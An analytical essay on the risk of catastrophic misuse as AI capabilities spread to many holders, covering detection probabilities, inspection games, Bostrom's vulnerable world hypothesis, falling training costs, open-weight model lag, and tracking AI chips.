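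### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose that N holders have a catastrophic capability and that each tries to use it in a given year with probability p. The authorities stop any attempt with probability d, and for now every attempt they miss succeeds. A single holder then succeeds that year with probability p(1 − d), and does not with probability 1 − p(1 − d). If the holders act independently, the chance that none succeeds is this second number multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

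1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^N

The table takes p as 1%. Its third column takes d as 90%, the IAEA's "high" level of detection.

| Holders | Expected attempts per year | Yearly risk if the authorities stop 90% | Share they must stop to keep the yearly risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 63% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.999% |

When the yearly risk of a successful attempt is small, it is roughly N × p × (1 − d), where N is the number of holders, p is the chance that a given holder makes an attempt that year, and d is the share of attempts the authorities stop. Doubling the number of holders therefore doubles the risk, unless the authorities halve the share of attempts they miss. If two holders make an attempt about once in fifty years, stopping half of the attempts keeps the risk at about 1% a year. At the same rate per holder,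 a thousand holders make ten attempts a year, and the authorities can miss only one in a thousand if the risk is to stay at that level.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula without the policing term to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it. The median is about 0.7/(N × p) years. For N, Sotos uses the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, supposing that someone discovers a destructive technique they could all use. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates a median of 3.8 years if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a year. The median would be 251 years if an attack also took a lot of money, leaving only 2,755 holders. The estimate depends heavily on who counts as a holder, and p is at least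 as uncertain.

These figures are for a constant number of holders. With Sotos's correction for growth, an increase of 1% a year cuts a median of 600 years to about 190. If the number doubled every year, which is conceivable for software that anyone can copy, the same correction would cut the 251 years to between seven and eight.

### False alarms

Authorities can usually stop more attempts by making their checks more sensitive, but they then accuse more innocent people. Suppose they monitor 100,000 sites, of which 10 are breaking a rule. The monitoring flags 90% of the violators and, by mistake, 1% of everyone else. It produces 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred leads to a violator. With 10 violators among only 200 sites, the same monitoring would produce 9 true alarms and about 2 false ones.

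If a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it cuts the list to about 8 violators and 10 innocent sites. But this takes a thousand follow-up checks, and the authorities miss two violators instead of one. The mistakes may also be related, since an unusual but legitimate pattern of computer use that confuses one automated monitor could easily confuse another.

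Statisticians have long studied this trade-off. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) distinguishes false alarms (errors of the first kind) from missed violations (errors of the second kind), and includes both because inspectors with limited resources cannot watch everything. In medical research, convention usually fixes the acceptable rate of false alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, argue that nuclear inspectors cannot rely on convention to set this rate, since a false accusation can have serious consequences for the inspectorate as well as the accused. Avenhaus and Canty, in *Inspector Leadership*, observe that the great majority of inspected parties obey the rules. False alarms can therefore easily outnumber true ones.

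### When inspection deters

Inspections can also discourage people from trying, which lowers p. Inspection games are mathematical models of this effect, in which an inspector has limited resources and an inspected party may gain from breaking a rule. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces them to work by Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963, prompted by the wish to monitor US-Soviet arms control agreements. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, treat the subject as an extension of statistical testing, which is needed because a violator, unlike a disease, plans around the test.

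In the simplest version, a violator gains g if the inspector misses the violation and loses b if the inspector finds it. Obeying the rule brings neither gain nor loss. If q is the chance that the inspector finds the violation, breaking the rule is worth (1 − q)g − qb on average. This is zero or less, and a violator who cares only about the average has no reason to go ahead, when

q ≥ g/(g + b)

If the loss equals the gain, the inspector must find at least half of all violations. If the loss is nine times the gain, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times the gain, 1% is enough. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for rare inspections, provided the violator believes in the penalties and has something to lose.

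The required probability of detection stays the same as the number of sites grows, so the number of inspections must grow in proportion. To reach 10%, an inspectorate whose visits never miss a violation needs 10 visits a year for 100 independently owned sites and 10,000 for 100,000 sites. If each visit finds only half of violations, it needs twice as many visits. The OPCW visits about one industrial plant in twenty each year. Even if a visit were certain to find a violation, by this formula that rate would deter a plant's owner from a one-year violation only if the loss were at least about 20 times the gain.

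Two-party treaties also make violations easier to deter, because each government is responsible for many sites. Suppose a government breaks the rules at ten sites and inspectors visit a random tenth of all its sites. They have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation, and the government is responsible for all ten. If ten unconnected groups each had one site, each would face only a 10% chance of being caught at the same inspection rate, and catching one might not deter the others much.

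Violators can also exploit the timing of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover, facing a violator who can count the visits. In a twelve-month case with one planned violation and a loss if caught equal to the gain if not, one visit leaves the violator an expected profit of 85% of the full gain. Six visits reduce it to 18%, and nine to about 1%. One visit achieves so little partly because the violator can wait until it has happened.

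An inspector can do better by committing in advance to a random schedule and announcing the odds, but not the dates. In the ordinary inspection game, each side acts unpredictably and some violations still happen. Von Stengel shows that when the inspector makes this commitment, the inspected party obeys the rule as long as any visits remain. This is a reason for a real inspectorate to publish how often it inspects and never reveal that the year's last visit is over.

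When a violation becomes more valuable the longer it lasts, inspection deters, according to Avenhaus and Krieger, if the expected time to detection is shorter than b divided by the violator's gain per unit of time. In one of their examples, the inspector makes one interim visit, on any of three possible dates, and a final inspection that always finds a violation. If the visit is always on the middle date, the violator has up to 2 periods before detection. Choosing the date at random, with the best probabilities, reduces this to 1.83. The condition applies well to a secret training run, which lasts weeks or months, but poorly to an attack with a copied model, because the attacker may get everything they wanted before any inspection is due.

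All these conditions require some knowledge of what violators stand to gain and lose. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that, for a single state, choosing an inspection effort that deters it amounts to choosing a probability of detection. When several states have different incentives, no single probability can replace judgements about each of them. If a 10% chance of detection deters one state and another needs 60%, a uniform 35% wastes effort on the first and fails to deter the second. Some IAEA administrators still tried to set a single probability, and the statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) uses game theory to look for a rational way to divide inspections among states. But an inspectorate that acts on such a result has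 to tell some governments that it trusts them less than others. With thousands of private holders, it would not know whose incentives to estimate.

### People who do not fear punishment

If a violator does not care about punishment, b is zero, g/(g + b) equals 1, and the inspector has to find every violation. Someone who wants to die in the attack, or who would enjoy a public trial, may count capture as a benefit, and then no probability of detection is high enough. An anonymous attacker is almost as hard to deter, because they expect never to face the penalty, however severe it is.

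The prospect of failure can still deter some people. A plot takes time and money, and a person who expects the police to stop it may choose something easier. But someone who wants mass death enough to give up everything for it will think even a small chance of success is worth the effort. Inspection won't deter such people, so it works only if it stops the attempt.

Deterrence remains valuable because it can reduce the number of holders who might attempt misuse. In the earlier example of 1,000 holders, punishment might completely deter 990. If the other ten each still had a 1% chance of trying in a given year, and the authorities still stopped 90% of attempts, the yearly risk would fall from 63% to 1%. But the undeterred group grows with the total. If the same 1% share held among 100,000 holders, 1,000 would be undeterred and the risk would return to 63%.

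### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers an extreme case. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Bostrom imagines what would have followed if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. This "easy nukes" discovery would not have stayed secret for long, because Szilard would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed researchers would have had time to work out the reason. Many cities would have been destroyed before glass and batteries could be confiscated. In reality the material for a bomb is hard to make, which Bostrom regards as luck.

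Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world cannot reliably solve problems that require states to cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them.

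Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they number more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He argues that if destruction is easy enough, deterrence will not protect civilisation from them, even if the police are certain to catch every perpetrator afterwards.

Bostrom proposes two general remedies. One is preventive policing that can intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. In the most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. Bostrom thinks this may soon be affordable. The other is global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous conflicts between states and to make every state police its own territory. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions,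 a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

Both remedies would have to exist before the danger appears. A blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's result a week after it is published, whereas a surveillance system takes years to build. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but admits that its existence would make oppression more likely. False alarms are also a problem. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The monitoring in the earlier example produces about that ratio, with 1,000 false alarms and 9 true ones.

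Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance is conditional on a technology with which one malicious use could kill billions. A commenter on the forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes this point to defend him against critics who read the paper as a call for mass surveillance now. Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology will ever exist, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it won't. The case for surveillance is therefore only as strong as the probability that the paper's hypothesis is true, and the paper explicitly does not weigh that case against the dangers of surveillance.

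The economist Robin Hanson objects to that omission in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Research has found that more governance brings many problems as well as advantages, and Hanson thinks a paper looking for new benefits should also look for new harms. He also warns against designing institutions around extreme and unlikely cases, since equally extreme cases count against strong government. For example, a world state that fell into the wrong hands might be impossible to remove, a danger Bostrom also acknowledges. They disagree partly about whether anyone can usefully compare two disasters whose probabilities are unknown.

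Hanson also asks for data on the common claim that technology is making it easier for individuals and small groups to do great harm. Hanson had not seen a data series that shows this trend. The post quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. It also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of the lethality of weapons. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

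This is a serious objection to the claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable, but it is weaker as a forecast. If the need for large teams has kept the worst weapons away from individuals, a technology that does a team's work would remove that barrier, and the historical record would contain little warning of it. Still, Hanson's evidence suggests that pessimists should have to show, for a particular capability, which part of the team's work an AI system can now do.

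Defences can also close a vulnerability without surveillance. In Sotos's model, a defence that makes an attack harmless reduces the number of people able to end civilisation. Sotos is not very hopeful about this in biology, where a defence has to reach the whole population in time and attackers can switch to a new organism.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula assumes that holders are identical and independent, that every attempt succeeds unless someone stops it, and that every successful attempt is catastrophic. None of these assumptions is realistic, and correcting them would raise the formula's result in some cases and lower it in others.

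Some holders are much more likely to attack than others. In the calculation with 2,755 holders, giving one of them a 15% yearly chance of attacking cuts the median survival time from 251 years to 4.2, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. If the average stays fixed, however, it matters little how the risk is spread. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 holders are certain to try each year and the other 990 never do. The yearly risk is then 65%, compared with 63% when the risk is spread evenly. The best response does change, because the authorities could concentrate on those ten people if they knew who they were. Bostrom suggests that screening could help in the first years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it.

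The average may also change as a capability spreads. A value of 1% is far too high for a random sample of the public. If only one person in a million would try in a given year, 1,000 randomly chosen holders would produce a yearly risk of 0.1% without any policing, and a million holders would produce a risk of 63%. But people choose whether to download a model, and those who intend to misuse it have a particular reason to download it. The first holders also tend to be governments and companies with a lot to lose, so the most dangerous holders may well arrive late.

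Attempts are unlikely to be independent, because wars, ideologies and publicity about earlier attacks affect many people at once. Suppose that nobody tries in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth year each of the 1,000 holders tries with probability 10%. Each holder's average chance of trying is still 1% a year, but the chance of at least one success in a randomly chosen year drops from 63% to about 10%. The expected number of successes is still one a year, but they arrive about ten at a time, which could overwhelm hospitals and police forces that would have coped with one.

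Detection can also fail for everyone at once. If all the authorities rely on the same monitoring software and a method of evading it becomes public, d falls to zero for every holder who learns the method. Suppose the software stops every attempt in nine years out of ten and none in the tenth. It stops 90% on average, but with 1,000 holders, a success in the tenth year is almost certain. A second, unrelated method of detection would reduce this risk, but more copies of the same monitor would not.

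Many attempts fail even when nobody interferes, as Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks did. If s is the chance that an attempt works without interference, p(1 − d) becomes p × s × (1 − d). If s is 10%, the yearly risk with 1,000 holders falls from 63% to about 10%. If s is 1%, it falls to 1%, the same as if the authorities stopped 99.9% of attempts and all the others worked. A capable AI assistant could raise s, and going from 1% to 10% would make the yearly risk about ten times as high, even if there were no more holders and nobody became more malicious.

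Finally, an attack can succeed and still fall far short of a catastrophe. If one success in twenty becomes catastrophic, the yearly risk of catastrophe with 1,000 holders is about 5%. The harm from one success is very uncertain. Bostrom suggests treating it as roughly equally likely that a new technology of this kind would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. On that view, halving the number of people who want to cause mass death might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Halving would be decisive only in the narrow range of cases where the full number is just enough to devastate civilisation and half of it is not. If one person could kill everyone, a single attacker is enough, and if each could kill only a million, even the full number may be too few.

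Smaller attacks would also change the later odds. A government that has just suffered one may fund better monitoring and close the route the attackers used, which raises d. Imitators may learn from the same attack what works, which raises both p and s. Neither effect can occur under the formula's original assumptions, because the first successful attack is already the catastrophe.

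## How AI capabilities pass from a few holders to many

Training a frontier model takes so much compute that the first holder of a new catastrophic capability will probably be a large developer or a state. Others can follow by training a similar model more cheaply, copying the first model's behaviour, or downloading or stealing its weights. How quickly they can do this determines how long controls designed for a few holders remain useful.

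### From one holder to the next

Training gets cheaper because better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, while better chips reduce the price of each operation. A latecomer can then train a model with the same ability without access to the original model. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026), a post for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model it released in 2025. Both took the same amount of compute to train, but the newer one does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

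When a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without repeating the training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Downloading them takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

A developer can also copy a model's behaviour from its outputs, a method called distillation. The developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains a smaller model to give similar ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took about 3% of the compute used to train the original. However, its developers had full access to the original model, and someone who sees only a chatbot's written answers has less information to train on. Distillation helps a developer catch up with a stronger model but doesn't by itself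 produce abilities beyond that model's.

Thieves need only one copy of the weights, and Barnett points out that ordinary training creates many, because developers spread the model across many chips and save versions as they go. Software leaked from a government can spread very quickly. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Within about ten weeks, other attackers had used it in two worldwide outbreaks, WannaCry and NotPetya. NotPetya did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Microsoft had issued a patch a month before the leak, but many organisations had not installed it.

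All these routes matter more because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), but that a cluster of only a few can run it.

### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced systems can do at the time. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox or hack a power grid.

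Frontier AI models keep getting more expensive to develop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But any given level of ability gets cheaper to match after someone first reaches it.

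Toner illustrates the difference with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which, unlike in reality, a small bomb needs less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, governments could control the bomb by monitoring large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective each year.

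What a tool can achieve depends on its target. Toner considers export controls on chips useless for preventing someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Terrorism with AI is a fixed-capability problem, since a pathogen stays just as deadly when a better model exists elsewhere. An agreement between two governments not to build anything stronger than today's best models is a frontier problem, and Cold War tools suit it better.

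### The falling price of a given score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured how fast the cost of using a fixed level of AI ability falls. For five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, the sciences and games of skill, they looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles.

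One example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini reached that score at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna reached it at 0.04 cents a question, roughly 725 times less.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors arrive. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from models using fewer resources. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms improve around threefold a year. They looked only at open models, to remove the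 effect of competition, and then allowed for cheaper hardware.

Other measures show prices falling much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and adjusted them for model quality. The resulting index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length before answering and the amount of text they use grew faster than the price of text fell. Zhu's index describes the market that ordinary buyers face. An attacker needs only the cheapest model that is good enough, which is closer to what Roodman and Bye measured, but an attacker who wants finished work will also have to pay for the long reasoning.

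### How fast training gets cheaper

These are prices for running models. The corresponding measure for training is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Barnett reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

The lowest figure in the range, threefold, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found the same figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale to compare models of different ages. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of ability, MIRI drew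 a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, and measured how steeply the line fell.

| Estimate | What it rests on | Yearly fall in compute | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023, statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
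| The same study | Direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI | Models of 2023–2025, median of the lines | 16-fold | – |
| MIRI | The same lines, weighted by judgement | 60-fold | – |
| Ho's personal best guess, 2026 | All training, informal judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The later data include post-training, in which developers teach an already trained model to follow instructions and reason. Post-training has recently brought large gains. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, also distorts the count, because researchers usually record only the small model's compute.

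The data are also thin. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies an implausible 244 million-fold progress a year. Statistical models avoid such results by imposing assumptions. Ho's model, for example, assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given date, and Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times lower. MIRI's two figures, 16 and 60, differ only because they average the same lines in different ways. MIRI expects about 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

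Test scores may also improve faster than the abilities that matter. In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one participant found it reasonable that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought that rate was too high as a measure of algorithmic progress.

Who benefits from algorithmic progress depends on its source. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to two innovations that work better the more compute a developer has. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the study's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient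 at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a small group gains less from new methods than a large company does. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and the study extrapolated from there to 10^23. Ho thinks better data explain much of recent progress, and good data may help small developers just as much as large ones.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and a determined small organisation could raise $100,000. The cost has to fall 1,000-fold before the organisation can afford it. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, that will take log(1,000)/log(r) years.

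| Yearly fall in training cost | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 4-fold | 5 |
| 10-fold | 3 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 |

Cheaper chips shorten these times. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a dollar also buys 30% more computation each year, costs fall 3.9-fold a year and the wait drops from 6.3 years to about 5.1. A slowdown like the one in running costs would lengthen the wait. The organisation would also need people who know how to train a model.

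A compute threshold becomes outdated as fast as algorithms improve. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today and algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, it will take 10^23 in three years. A threshold still set at 10^26 would then be 1,000 times too high to cover it.

### How far open-weight models lag

Few groups will wait years for training to become affordable if they can download an equivalent model within months. Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match proprietary ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the time from the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score to the day the weights became public.

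| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

Open-weight models' lag behind the leading models grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

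Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar answer using data from METR, an organisation that rates models by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks they can complete. Open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla also cites Epoch AI's average gap of about four months on a broad index of abilities. Models small enough for a home computer are further behind, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best of them at most a year behind the frontier on several measures.

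These figures depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models from many years, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

None of these indexes measures how much a model would help with a biological or cyber attack. METR's tasks are the closest to hacking, since most of them involve software. GPQA includes biology questions, but multiple-choice answers are a poor guide to whether a model can troubleshoot a failed experiment. The lag for a dangerous skill could be longer than the general lag if developers keep dangerous material out of the training data, or shorter if someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on that material.

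In an early 2025 assessment of its Deep Research system, which Toner quotes, OpenAI judged that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If open-weight models followed with their usual lag of two to six months, they reached that system's general level during 2025. Only tests of each open-weight model could show whether it also matched the system's ability to help with biology.

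### Kembery's forecast from 2024

Kembery anticipated much of this in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (July 2024). The paper calls the usual approach to regulation "Big Compute", because that approach assumes that dangerous models will need huge clusters that governments can find. Kembery expected five developments, which the paper calls SHADOW, to undermine that assumption: small, hidden and augmented models, decentralised processes and open-weight models.

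Small models need so little compute that they fall below thresholds. Kembery used an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year, or 1,000-fold in five years. On that trend, matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year for algorithms alone, a 1,000-fold fall would come by mid-2027, but at threefold a year it would take until late 2030. The abilities of models that run on home computers show that the general direction was right.

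A model may escape regulators because it falls below the reporting threshold, its developer fails to report it, or it comes from another country. Foreign models have become important. The timeline of key open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) has nine entries between January 2025 and July 2026, and eight are from Chinese developers. A rule that bound only American companies would have covered one of them.

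Augmented models gain abilities after training through better prompts, fine-tuning or supporting software. Kembery cited research showing that such methods could match the gains from 5 to 20 times more training compute for under 1% of the cost, and worried that these "capability keys" would circulate online and make old models dangerous. The largest later gain of this kind came from training models to reason before answering, which Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 cut the compute needed on some benchmarks roughly tenfold. Training a model this way takes more skill than copying a prompt, but developers can do it with an existing model, so a risk assessment made at release can go out of date.

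Decentralised computing and training have so far done less to spread AI capabilities. In 2024 Kembery described a compute-sharing network that offered 85 high-end GPUs, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Companies and smaller groups still publish research on distributed training, but the leading open-weight models in Raschka's comparison all came from companies rather than volunteer networks.

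Kembery thought an open-weight model might take the overall lead at about the time the paper appeared. Llama 3.1 405B came out that month and was 71 days behind on Raschka's measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the performance gap briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. Kembery also took Meta's commitment to open weights as a sign of what would follow, but Lambert's timeline has no Meta model after Llama 3.1 until at least the summer of 2026. Other companies continued to release open-weight models after Meta changed its policy.

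### The attempt to control cryptography

Governments have tried to stop useful software from spreading before. During the Second World War, codebreaking needed special machines, and the US Navy paid about $50,000 for each of its electromechanical "bombes". For decades afterwards, the NSA and its British counterpart kept most serious research on codes secret, helped by the high price of computers.

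Their control weakened in 1976 and 1977, when American academics published methods for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. British government mathematicians had already found the same methods, but keeping them secret did not prevent others from finding them again. Ordinary people still lacked computers fast enough to use the methods comfortably, but by the early 1990s many had such computers.

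The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges. Supporters printed the program's source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. The government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials obtain the keys, but hardly anyone bought it. The government dropped most of the export restrictions in 2000.

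The controls had an effect while they lasted. American companies shipped deliberately weak encryption to foreign customers for years, and in 1995 a French student broke one such key in about eight days. But the controls mostly harmed people who obeyed them, and anyone determined to have strong encryption could still get it.

An open-weight model is in much the same position as the encryption program PGP was after 1991. The files are already abroad, many businesses want them, and the hardware to run them is on sale. Training a frontier model is different because it requires an enormous number of chips, whereas a mathematician could invent a cipher with pencil and paper. The stakes also differ, because encryption mainly protects its users. The failure to control it did limited harm and helped to make online banking safe. The spread of a model that helps people make pathogens would bring no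 comparable benefit, except where the same model also helps to defend against them.

### Limits on what new holders can do

The developer of a frontier model can do more with it than a person who obtains its weights, because the developer can run a very large number of copies at once, while a small group with one server can run only a few. This difference matters more in a cyber attack that searches thousands of networks at the same time than in biology, where a novice might need advice from only one copy for several months. Barnett notes that some models become more capable when they reason for longer. If a dangerous ability appears only with a great deal of reasoning, it may be confined to large clusters that governments can already watch.

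This limit also applies to a fixed level of capability, and it weakens as running costs fall. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. A group can also rent machines for the few weeks it needs them.

Frontier developers keep a lead, which lets them discover a dangerous ability before most other people can use it. But on current measures, that lead gives the rest of the world three or four months' warning, counted from a model's public release. Preparations that take longer have to begin while the model is still private, or be based on a forecast.

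High scores don't always carry over to practical work, which is the best evidence against alarm. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its index of abilities, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to data showing that cyber incidents stayed flat after the release of Claude Fable 5, although only a few months had passed and Anthropic controls access to that model. Zhu found that leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models but shifted the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, which is large compared with the main index's 0.73. Measurements of how quickly abilities spread could be wrong by a similar margin.

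A model can be useful to an attacker without matching an employee's standard every time. A hacker who gets a bad answer usually finds out within minutes and can easily try again, so a model that succeeds one time in ten may still be very useful. In biology, a mistake can take weeks to discover, and Aum Shinrikyo never noticed that its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. A novice using an unreliable model would still face much of the same difficulty, until models can catch such errors themselves.

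## Tracking AI chips and checking how they are used

Frontier developers keep a lead of a few months over everyone else, but a government can use that time only if it knows who is training what. Training takes chips, so most proposals for verifying limits on AI involve first finding the chips and then checking what their owners do with them. Both steps are fairly practical for the largest data centres and get much harder as clusters get smaller.

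### Finding the large data centres

Few companies can make an AI chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most of these processors come from a manufacturing process that only two or three plants can run. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that the chips need. Inspectors could use each of these chokepoints to record new chips before anyone ships them. China is building its own supply chain, so a complete record would need Chinese cooperation.

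Large data centres are also hard to hide because of the electricity they use. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many proposals use as a unit of computing power, draws 700 watts. A hundred thousand of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the substations and transmission lines that supply such a site are visible even in public satellite images. Sixteen H100s are harder to detect this way because they need only about 11 kilowatts, as much as some home car chargers.

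Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be to foreign inspectors looking for clusters of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. The ratings are based on their judgement, not on tests.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity monitoring | High | High | – | – | – |
| Satellite and aerial images | High | High | Some | – | – |
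| Inspections | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Sales and supply records | High | High | High | High | High |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High | High |

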